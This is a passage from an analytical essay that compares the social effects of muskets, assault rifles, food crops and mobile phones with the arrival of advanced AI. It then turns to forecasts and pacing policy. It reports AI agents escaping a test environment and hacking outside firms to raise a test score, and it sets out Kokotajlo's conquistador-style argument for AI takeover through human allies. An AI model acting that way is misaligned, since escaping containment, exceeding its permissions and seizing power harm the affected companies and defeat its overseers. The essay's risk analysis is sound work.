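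Muskets posed the same problem in North America, because warriors there also favoured ambushes. But an army that wanted to destroy a people, as the Haudenosaunee destroyed the Wendat confederacy, had to take towns, and walls with gunmen behind them made this much harder. Trenches and rifle pits had the same effect in New Zealand. Herds, however, cannot stay behind walls for long because they have to graze, and in Uganda many animals died from being kept in guarded enclosures.

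| | Northeast America, about 1700 | Karamoja, 1990s | Karamoja, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the weapon favour defence? | In sieges, but not in ambushes | No | No, but raiders have fewer guns |
| Can small bands strike alone? | Yes, but they cannot destroy a town | Yes, and they can sell the cattle | Less easily |
| Can leaders restrain young men? | Partly, by sending them to fight elsewhere | Rarely | More often, through fines in cattle |
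| Who can guarantee a settlement? | The French governor, as mediator | Nobody | The army and local peace committees |
| Result | A general peace with local wars | Very high death rates | About ten years of relative calm |

Leaders' control over young men affects whether a bargain is worth making. At Montreal, a delegation could offer its nation's restraint, even if some warriors ignored it. A Matheniko elder in the 1990s could offer very little, because the young men who owned the rifles did not need his permission. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, describes settlements brokered by elders as binding on everyone involved. They bind fighters only if the fighters still see themselves as members of a community that can punish them.

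Village courts in Enga ended wars without removing the rifles, which Uganda's experience alone would suggest is impossible. But the fighting returned, which suggests a limit to what a guarantor can do. Karamoja's calmest years combined fewer guns, an army that could respond to raids, and elders with a rule they could enforce. We can't tell from one region which of these was essential, but the 2001 campaign shows that partial disarmament can be worse than none when those who comply are left unprotected.

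## Would the conflicts have happened anyway? What statistical studies show

Debates about speed and parity rest on the assumption that a new technology changes how much people fight, which Ballara doubts for New Zealand. She thinks Māori would have fought most of the Musket Wars even without muskets. If the same holds elsewhere, guns and horses may often have arrived where war was coming anyway, and historians may have blamed them for too much of the fighting.

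The history of a single place cannot show whether its wars would have happened without guns, because we cannot observe the same place in the 1820s without them. Timing is also a poor guide. If a chief bought muskets in March and attacked in June, having them may have tempted him to attack, or he may have bought them because he already meant to. A drought or a new trading port could also have led to both the purchase and the war.

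Researchers can get around this problem with a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes conditions in some places but not in similar ones. Suppose a country relaxes its gun laws, and killings then rise from 100 to 150 a year in foreign districts near its border. In similar districts near the border of a country that has kept its laws, killings rise from 100 to 120. This suggests that 20 of the 50 extra killings in the first group would have happened anyway, which leaves 30 to attribute to the change in the law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

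### Assault rifles on the Mexican border

In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban expired on schedule in September 2004, so its end was not a response to events in Mexico. Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had no bans of their own, while California had one from 1989 and kept it. In *Cross-Border Spillover*, Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013) used this difference to test whether access to guns increases violence in Mexico.

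Dube and colleagues studied 106 Mexican municipalities within 100 miles of the border from 2002 to 2006. These dates leave out 2001, when cartel violence jumped after the trafficker Joaquín Guzmán escaped from prison, and nearly all of the army's campaign against the cartels, which began in December 2006. After the ban ended, homicides rose 60 percent more in municipalities at the crossings into Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in those 100 miles away. They estimate that the end of the ban caused at least 238 additional deaths a year, about 21 percent of all homicides in the area.

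Several findings suggest that the rifles were the cause. Almost all the additional deaths were shootings. Mexican soldiers seized more rifles near these crossings, but the change in handgun seizures was too small to distinguish from chance. Homicides rose within three months of the ban's end. The result held after Dube and colleagues controlled for drug seizures, incomes, migration and police numbers.

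The effect depended heavily on local politics. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had dominated Mexican elections for about seven decades. A cartel could bribe a PRI mayor to leave it alone and expect the next mayor to keep the bargain. When other parties began to win local elections, cartels could no longer count on such deals, and rivals moved into their territory.

Dube and colleagues measured political competition by the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of each party's squared vote share. Two parties with half the vote each give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. The average near the border was 2.2. If every municipality had been at that average, the end of the ban would have caused an estimated 118 additional deaths a year. At about 2.6 parties, one standard deviation higher, the estimate is 444. The estimate of 118 is only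 weakly statistically significant, so the guns may have had little effect where politics was less competitive.

This fits the account of bargaining in which a lasting authority makes promises believable. The PRI was a corrupt guarantor, but a lasting one, and rifles did the most harm where it had lost control.

However, only three of the 38 municipalities directly on the border face California, and one cartel, based in Tijuana, largely controlled that area. Anything unusual about that cartel after 2004 could therefore look like an effect of California's law. The estimated effect also varies with the method. NYU DRI's *Are Lax US Gun Laws Spilling Violence into Mexico?* (2011), a summary of an early draft, gives at least 158 additional deaths a year, and other calculations in the published article range from 160 to 330.

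The start of the ban in 1994 had no detectable effect on homicides in Mexico. Dube and colleagues suggest this was because PRI mayors still kept the peace among traffickers at the time. They also point out that a ban on sales leaves existing guns in circulation, so ending sales may affect violence more slowly than resuming them. Similarly, violence in Uganda's Karamoja region fell after soldiers collected rifles that people already had.

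### Potatoes in Europe

A new crop can affect war in opposite ways. More food from the same land may make land less worth fighting over and raise wages, so that fewer people want to be soldiers. But it also makes armies cheaper to feed, as Belich argues potatoes did in New Zealand.

Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*, tested which effect was stronger when potatoes arrived from the Americas. They divided Europe, the Near East and North Africa into 274 squares, each 400 kilometres across, and counted the battles in each square in each fifty-year period. They then compared squares with soil and climate suitable for potatoes with squares without them, before and after 1700.

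Conflict fell more in squares better suited to potatoes. A square whose suitability was one standard deviation higher had 1.74 fewer conflicts per fifty years after 1700. Iyigun and colleagues call this effect sizable but plausible, since the number of conflicts varied enormously from square to square. But the average square had only 1.79 conflicts per fifty years, so the estimated fall is almost as large as the average, which is a lot to attribute to one crop. Potatoes seem to have made new conflicts less likely to start, but there is no clear sign that they shortened those that did. The effect was no larger after very cold winters than after mild ones, which suggests that protection from famine was not the main reason.

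There are good reasons to doubt this result. Nobody knows when farmers in each region adopted potatoes, so Iyigun and colleagues assumed 1700 for all of them, although potatoes did not become an important crop in France, Austria and Russia until the late eighteenth century. Land that suits potatoes also nearly always suits wheat, with a correlation of 0.96. They allow for this statistically, but it leaves little difference between the two crops from which to estimate the effect of potatoes. The estimates for each half-century after 1700 are too uncertain to rely on individually, and the overall result loses statistical significance once they allow for potatoes in neighbouring squares.

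Iyigun and colleagues excluded colonial and naval battles from their count. There were 4 of these in the fifteenth century and 719 in the nineteenth. If better-fed European states fought less at home and more overseas, as Japan did after its own reforms, the data would show only the decline at home. In the abstract of a 2017 draft, *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900*, they attributed the fall in conflict to fewer civil wars, but they dropped this explanation from the 2019 abstract.

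### Maize in Africa

Maize, also from the Americas, reached West Africa in the seventeenth century, and its effects were much less peaceful. It yielded about 46 percent more food energy per hectare than millet and sorghum and needed less labour. The historians Alfred Crosby and Philip Curtin had suggested that American crops fed the population growth that sustained the slave trade. Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Maize and precolonial Africa*, tested this idea by comparing countries with more and less land suited to maize, before and after it arrived.

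"Maize and Precolonial Africa" finds that population density and slave exports both grew more in the countries suited to maize. For the average country, it attributes to maize nearly 22 percent of population growth between 1600 and 1900 and 6 percent of the rise in slave exports at the height of the trade. It finds little evidence that maize reduced conflict, and the crop may have increased it.

They explain the link with a simple model in which a ruling elite decides how many people to put to work on the land and how many to sell. Each additional farm worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so beyond a certain point the elite gains more by selling a person abroad than by keeping them. A better crop raises the population, and in the long run the number of people sold rises in proportion to the productivity of the land. The model leaves out war and most of what African rulers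 cared about, but it shows why more food may not make people safer when there is a foreign market for captives.

The main difficulty is that maize spread just as the trade in guns and captives was growing fast. Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz allow for changes that affected the whole continent and for differences in contact with Europeans. But if countries with good maize land also received more guns for other reasons, their estimate of maize's effect would include some of the harm that guns did. Their country-level data may also hide large differences between a raiding kingdom and the villages it raided.

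### Mobile phones in Africa

Mobile phones spread across much of Africa within about twenty years, often to places that had never had a landline. They fit the definition of a capability jump much better than potatoes do. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, argue that phones make it easier to organise violence because rebel leaders can use them to direct scattered groups, check that fighters are doing their part, and spread news of government killings. Charles Taylor, who led a rebellion in Liberia, reportedly used mobile phones to control his commanders.

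Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly political violence in 2008. Squares with coverage were more likely to have violence, even after controlling for population, income, past conflict and distance from the capital. The link also held when they followed the same squares for three years, which rules out explanations based on fixed features such as mountains.

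Phone companies might choose where to build based on how safe a place is, so the researchers also used a method that relies only on differences in coverage that come from how well countries regulate the phone industry. The method assumes that regulation affects violence only through phones, and a commentator in Washington Monthly expected this part of the argument to draw criticism. A government that regulates phone companies well may also run better courts and police, which would tend to reduce violence. This particular flaw would therefore probably hide some of the effect of phones rather than exaggerate it.

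Uneven reporting of violence is a more serious problem. The data come mainly from news reports, and journalists may hear about more killings where phones work. Suppose fighting broke out in 5 percent of squares, with or without phone coverage, and reporters learned of it in 80 percent of the affected squares with coverage and 60 percent of those without. The records would show violence in 4 percent of squares with coverage and 3 percent of those without, so phones would seem to raise the risk by a third even though they had no effect.

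Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that they counted only events in which someone died, which journalists are less likely to miss. They also found a weaker effect far from capitals, where poor reporting should matter most. Both points reduce the worry without removing it.

Other studies give mixed results. A study of Iraq by Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann, which Pierskalla and Hollenbach discuss, found that rebels carried out fewer successful attacks after phone coverage expanded. Shapiro and Weidmann attribute this to American and Iraqi forces listening to rebels' calls and taking tips from local people. Bailard (2015), who compared ethnic groups instead of squares on a map, found only mixed support for two possible explanations of the link between phone coverage and conflict in Africa, and described the matter as still a "black box".

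### How much each technology changed

| Technology | Place and period | Estimated effect | Conditions that seem to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles | Northern Mexico, 2002–06 | About 21 percent of homicides near the border | Nearly four times as many additional deaths where elections were closely fought |
| Potatoes | Europe, Near East and North Africa, 1400–1900 | Fewer conflicts after 1700 | Unclear |
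| Maize | Africa, 1400–1900 | About 6 percent of the rise in slave exports, and no fall in conflict | Foreign buyers for captives |
| Mobile phones | Africa, 2007–10 | More deadly political violence | The opposite result in Iraq, where armed forces used phones against rebels |

The evidence is most consistent for weapons. The Mexican result agrees with Whatley's finding that British gunpowder raised slave exports from Africa, although the two settings have little else in common. Food crops have no single effect. Potatoes may have reduced conflict in Europe, but they helped to sustain the Musket Wars, and the sweet potato eventually led to wars over land in Enga. How people could use the extra food seems to matter more than how much there was. Phones help whichever side can use them better, which may be the rebels in one country and the army in another. This pattern is a reasonable guess rather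 than an established result, because there are only one or two good studies of each technology.

The studies also suggest how much violence would have happened anyway. If Dube and colleagues are right, about four-fifths of the homicides near the border would have occurred if the American ban had stayed in force. Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz estimate that 94 percent of the rise in slave exports had causes other than maize. These estimates partly support Ballara, since most of the conflict in both cases had deeper causes, but they also partly support her critics, because a fifth of all homicides is a great many deaths to result from a change in another country's law.

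But muskets probably had a much larger effect in the Musket Wars than these figures indicate. Mexican cartels already had plenty of guns in 2004, so the study measures the effect of adding better ones. Ngāpuhi went from almost no muskets to hundreds while many of its opponents had none.

Difference-in-differences is also poorly suited to arms races because it needs places that the technology did not affect, and an arms race leaves few of them. Ngāpuhi's muskets affected even people hundreds of kilometres away. Anyone who compared armed and unarmed tribes in the 1820s would have found heavy losses among the unarmed and might have concluded that muskets made people safer, although muskets had caused much of the killing in both groups.

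### The quiet cases that go missing

The statistical studies have a great advantage over the histories because they include places where no conflict broke out. Iyigun and colleagues counted every square on their map, including those with no battles. Historians usually start from a war and look back for its causes, so they rarely write about places that bought guns and stayed at peace.

Recording wars more often than peaceful adoptions can badly distort the evidence. Suppose that 100 societies adopt a new weapon and 20 fall into war. If historians record 90 percent of the wars but only 10 percent of the peaceful cases, their books will describe 18 wars and 8 peaceful adoptions. A reader would conclude that the weapon leads to war about 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the seven main cases probably have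 the same bias.

The surviving evidence also depends on what people built and wrote. The blogger criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, describes what the historian Benjamin Breen calls the "wooden stupa effect". In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire and nothing remains of them, while stone monuments elsewhere lasted. Evidence of peace among people without writing is lost even more easily, because a massacre may be remembered in songs and leave burnt villages, while a generation without one leaves little trace.

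Some quiet adoptions are known, and they are a useful check:

- Phone coverage reached 37 percent of the squares that Pierskalla and Hollenbach studied, or about 3,950, while only about 350 squares in all had deadly political violence in 2008. Even if every one of the violent squares had coverage, more than nine in ten of the squares with phones had no recorded violence that year. Elsewhere, Indian fishers used their phones to compare prices in nearby markets.
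- Sweet potatoes reached China from the Americas and survived drought better than other crops. Iyigun and colleagues cite the economist Ruixue Jia, who found in 2014 that drought became less likely to lead to peasant revolts where people grew them.
- Steel axes upset rank and trade among the Yir Yoront in Australia but did not lead to war.

None of these was a weapon, so they cannot show that guns often arrive without conflict. They do show that the main cases would look quite different if they had been chosen from useful things in general. The sweet potato also spread too slowly to count as a capability jump, and its arrival in Enga shows that a peaceful start can end in war generations later.

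### Seven cases and one wave of traders

Even a complete record would leave too few cases to compare. There are five proposed explanations for the outcomes and only seven cases. If each cause could only be present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Japan and New Zealand differed in their governments, but also in population, trade, exposure to disease, and whether they could make their own guns. Any of these differences might explain why Japan ended in a single state and New Zealand did not.

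The cases are also not independent. In six of the seven, the new technology came through European or American traders, colonists or governments. Their ships often also brought smallpox, missionaries, new crops and buyers for captives, and sometimes an army followed. If guns and epidemics usually arrived together, it is hard to separate their effects by comparing these cases. The Enga are the partial exception, because their rifles came largely through people in their own country, but Australian rule had already changed their society.

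Events in one place also affected others. Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz cite research by the economists James Fenske and Namrata Kala, who found that the suppression of the West African slave trade from 1807 increased conflict elsewhere in Africa. Two regions that supplied the same buyers are therefore closer to one case than to two. The same is true of the fighting around the Bay of Islands and the invasion of Rēkohu, because muskets from the Bay of Islands set off the migrations that led to the invasion.

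### What a fair sample would look like

For a fair sample, researchers would first list the places a technology reached and only then look at what happened next. Shipping records are a good source because they include a port whether or not a war followed. Researchers could list every Pacific island and stretch of coast that gun traders visited between 1780 and 1840, then record for each one when guns arrived, roughly how many, who controlled them, and how many people died in fighting over the next fifty years.

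The list would also need places that lacked the technology, either because people refused it, as Enga clans refused guns before 1990, or because traders never reached them. Without those places, nobody could say how often war would have broken out anyway. The list should also include technologies that spread without European traders in charge, such as the horses that probably reached the northern Rockies through Native trade networks before the colonists arrived.

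Deciding which societies to include in a study is difficult. *No True Scotland* examines five common ways of defining a technologically advanced society, including by its monuments, its art and its part in bringing about the Industrial Revolution. criticalmaas finds fault with all five and recommends including a wide range of societies. One reason is that technology changed more slowly in many older societies, so the effects of one invention had time to show before the next arrived. Researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each case, and linked cases would have to count for less than separate ones.

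Deaths would be the hardest thing to measure. Where nobody kept written records, archaeologists can look for wounds on skeletons, burnt houses and new fortifications. But this evidence gives rough rates at best, and even the death toll of the well-studied Musket Wars is uncertain. Researchers could easily miss a small rise in killing after a new technology arrived, though they would still detect a catastrophe.

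## Does this history apply to AI?

Even a perfect record of guns, horses and phones would be a poor guide to AI if AI is a different kind of thing. As in the older cases, most countries get AI from abroad, because a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the leading systems. The United States and China develop their own, so their position is closer to Britain's in the Industrial Revolution than to that of Māori buying muskets. AI has also spread quickly since the chatbot ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022. People disagree mainly about how much and how soon AI will change society, and whether it will remain a tool.

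### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these increase the effective amount of training about 13-fold a year, and improvements made after the main training may triple that.

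A hypothetical example shows why this could matter suddenly. Suppose people do 1,000 units of research a year and AI does one, and that each year human effort grows by 5 percent while AI's grows tenfold. The total rises by only about 6 percent in the first year. After four years it is about eleven times its starting level, and AI does about nine-tenths of the work.

The example assumes that AI can replace people in every part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

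To show what such a pace would mean, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 arriving between 1925 and 1935. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which actually lasted thirteen days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

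The missile crisis example overstates the problem, because AI would speed up research more than diplomacy. Two governments could still take thirteen days over a crisis unless a new weapon forced them to act sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a more careful version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have less time to understand each invention and more pressure to act on it. Institutions also have their own delays. In the United States, the key meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

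If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, AI would bring one jump after another. The Enga had only a few years to adjust to rifles, but they did not have to absorb several other equally important inventions at once.

### Why the effects may take longer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. Ngāpuhi's early experience with muskets fits this view, because the guns made little difference for about ten years.

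*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, separates what AI can do from how widely people use it and how far it transforms society. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap suggests that researchers expect adoption to be much slower than invention. The dates themselves are weak evidence, though, because the medians had been 2060 and 2164 a year earlier, and rewording a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

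In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy. They call these social technologies because each reorganises relations among people, and each works by simplifying. A price reduces everything that went into making a product to one number, and a census reduces a population to tables. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, condenses the patterns in a huge body of text. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another stage in a Long Industrial Revolution that began two centuries ago. They expect it to ease some old organisational problems, worsen others and create new ones.

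If they are right, the prefectures, land tax and compulsory schools of Meiji Japan may be a closer parallel to AI than muskets. They describe AI as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which understates what it can now do, since the best systems complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. But their argument about institutions also applies to very capable systems, which still have to work through offices, courts and firms, at least at first.

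Slower change may still do great harm. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an online essay, accepts that AI may resemble farming or industry but points out that both hurt most of the people who lived through them. Farming fed more people but left them with worse health and shorter lives for thousands of years. Death rates rose in Britain's industrial towns in the mid-nineteenth century. Vaccines and modern sanitation, by contrast, helped people almost at once. The essay suggests that technologies which change production or coordination tend to favour those who already have power. If superintelligent AI has brought a fairly good future by 2040, the essay puts the odds at two to one that people will agree there was a time when AI was clearly doing more harm than good.

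The evidence for this is thin. The writer began with the two examples that inspired the argument, then asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. ChatGPT listed benefits when asked a neutral question about their early effects and harms when asked a leading one. Still, the older cases support the main point. The sweet potato saved some Enga from famine, and their descendants fought over the valleys it had helped populate.

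### How fast AI is improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reports that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

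METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or roughly threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from earlier in 2026, already put the rate at tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, made up a large part of spending on computing. The slowdown had not come by November.

The measure is getting harder to use. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people read too much into the results, since many who share the graph treat progress on software tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace a large part of office work. A model that succeeds half the time may also be of little use where mistakes have serious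 consequences.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, starting around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones.

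Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview the next month that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

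Google DeepMind's report and METR's findings can both be true. METR measures what finished models can do, while Google DeepMind assessed whether AI had sped up the company's own research. Models can improve rapidly because companies spend more on computing, even if AI barely speeds up research. Neither finding shows how fast hospitals, courts or armies are changing, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think will matter most.

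More measurements may not settle the dispute. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the two sides disagree less about the machines than about how to read the history of technology. One side assumes that progress keeps accelerating over the long run, and the other doubts it. Predictions of continued acceleration have been wrong before. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from how quickly coal output doubled, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. METR's data cover a much shorter period than Adams's coal data, so they are better evidence about the next year than about the next twenty.

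### Conquest and adoption

Some writers compare AI to an invading people, which leads to different conclusions from comparing it to a weapon. Kokotajlo (2020) bases the invader comparison on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

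Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a huge region. AI would therefore not need godlike technology to take over the world. It might find allies, as Cortés did, so that people who followed its advice defeated those who did not.

Others objected that smallpox explained much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped this condition after reading three long histories. Critics who stress disease also point out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Albuquerque's victories involved no plague, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires. Kokotajlo also thinks the conquistadors rarely failed, which is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and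 only four are known to have survived.

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico. New Zealand is a rough test of this. Hongi Hika had a large advantage in muskets and knew the country far better than Cortés knew Mexico, but he won battles and did not build a state. Kamehameha did unite Hawai‘i with the help of imported guns, so whether better weapons are enough to take over may depend on local politics.

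Conquest and adoption differ in who controls the new power. Māori owned their muskets and decided whom to fight. The danger came from neighbours who shared their customs and could agree to end a feud through a marriage. The Aztecs faced strangers whose numbers, aims and weapons they did not understand. The informal essay *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* finds it hard to say what the Aztec emperor should have done, even with centuries of hindsight.

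The same essay compares Māori with Aboriginal Australians, who fared even worse under British settlement. Māori had quickly adopted guns, built strong fortifications and had chiefs the British could negotiate with. They won a treaty with some protection for their land, while Britain treated Australia as if nobody owned it. It also helped that Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years later, when the treatment of Aboriginal people had become a scandal. Adopting guns therefore probably strengthened Māori against Britain, but the guns had already contributed to perhaps 20,000 Māori deaths.

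The Musket Wars came up in a debate about AI. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) compares predictions of superintelligence to religious prophecies and thinks they are as likely to be wrong. One reader replied that European conquest is a better comparison, and cited the Musket Wars as a case where knowing what was coming helped some people, because tribes that armed early gained at their enemies' expense, although Māori as a whole lost badly.

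If people keep control of AI, the Musket Wars are the better guide, and the main danger is rival countries or companies. The conquistadors are the better guide if AI systems come to pursue their own goals. A country that acquired more AI to keep up with its rivals might then be like the Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés against the Aztecs. They won some privileges, such as the right to bear arms, but the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Farrell and Shalizi reject this second possibility, calling it a category error to treat language models as self-motivated agents in the making. MacAskill and Moorhouse take it seriously, but they also warn that the people who control superintelligence might use it to take over.

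### Where AI is like the older cases and where it differs

| | Guns, horses and rifles | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A few outside traders or colonists | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| After delivery | Much the same for years, or worn out | Improves several times a year |
| Supplier's control | Can stop selling, but cannot take back what is sold | Can change or withdraw most leading systems at any time |
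| Uses | Mainly war and hunting, though horses had many more | Almost any work with information |
| Who acts | A person | A person, or the system by itself |
| Examples to follow | Often other societies that already had the technology | None |

Having few suppliers makes unequal access likely. Ngāpuhi got guns first because ships preferred the Bay of Islands, and the countries closest to the leading AI companies may get new systems first. Having few suppliers could also make restraint easier, because a handful of companies can reach an agreement more easily than dozens of ship captains. But European gun sellers found restraint hard because a rival nation would make any sale they refused. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a similar rivalry today, in which a small group of American corporations leads AI research and China spends heavily on its own.

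Expectations can also set off an arms race, as they did in New Zealand, where tribes who had only heard of muskets dreaded them. Jedlička argues that the largest disruptions may come from people's expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Fisher and Severini add that believing AI will transform society pushes rivals to build it first. An arms race could therefore start even if Farrell and Shalizi are right about the technology.

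AI's constant improvement makes parity harder to reach. Late buyers in New Zealand could catch up because a musket bought in 1830 was little better than one bought in 1820. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, a country six months behind would have AI that handles tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. When task length doubled every seven months, the same delay would have left it with a little over half. Task length is not the same as power, but the leader's repeated gains could keep shifting the balance of power, which makes bargains hard to trust. Māori tribes went back to normal work once they had enough muskets, but a country could not do the same with AI that keeps improving.

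AI suppliers have even more power to cut off their customers than gun suppliers did. The museum Te Papa notes that musket owners needed a steady supply of gunpowder and lead, and sometimes repairs. Native people in New England lost their war against the colonists partly because their supplies stopped. An AI company can cut off a customer much faster, which leaves buyers dependent but could also help to enforce an agreement. It has no such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Japan escaped dependence by making its own guns, but few countries can afford to train a leading AI model.

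Because AI has so many uses, a society would give up more by refusing it than by refusing a weapon. Enga clans could do without guns in war and lose little else, but a country that refused AI might fall behind in medicine and industry as well as in war. On the other hand, a technology with so many peaceful uses may be less likely to cause war than the weapons in most of the older cases. Phones and sweet potatoes are also fair comparisons, and many places adopted them without fighting.

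Countries also have no earlier example to copy, because no society has yet lived through the arrival of advanced AI. Meiji leaders could move so fast partly because they borrowed conscription and other institutions that already worked in Europe. With AI, every country will have to work out its own rules while the technology changes.

The hardest difference to judge is that AI can act by itself. Muskets could not, so every earlier settlement was an agreement among people. The nearest parallel is the hired gunmen of Enga, who had little to gain from peace, but their employers could at least stop paying them. If an AI system pursued aims its owners did not share, a settlement between the owners might not stop it.

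## What institutions facing rapid AI change can learn from the cases

Governments and AI companies are choosing policies before anyone can know which of the older cases AI most resembles. The cases suggest four responses: slowing a technology down, controlling who gets it, setting up bodies to settle disputes and enforce rules, and dealing early with harms that build up slowly. In 2026, people tried or proposed a version of each for AI. By early December, the European Union's version was law, while most of the US federal measures were voluntary or only proposals.

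### Slowing the pace

The Tudor laws against enclosure are the main historical support for slowing a change, if Polanyi is right that they gave displaced villagers time to find other work. Powell's theory of war also supports slowing change, because rivals can more easily keep a bargain when power shifts between them gradually.

The idea gained support among AI developers after an accident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. He later suggested that AI might have to advance more slowly so that society could "harden".

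A week after the announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

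Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in September and set out a plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and lets the government block risky training. The law would also bar a company from using a much stronger model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could extend that period. He thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable.

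Anthropic itself has started with 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. During the delay, its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

METR's figures help explain why Anthropic will wait two weeks alone but not three months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 9 percent in 14 days and by 46 to 77 percent in 60 to 90 days. A company that waited alone would fall behind by less than this, because it could keep training models in the meantime. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months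 apart, so a company that waited a long time might still lose its lead.

A few youths ended the Enga clans' informal ban on guns in 1990, and European merchants failed to stop selling guns in West Africa. Both cases suggest that voluntary restraint is fragile, so a waiting period that the law imposes on every company has a better chance of lasting than one that a single company adopts.

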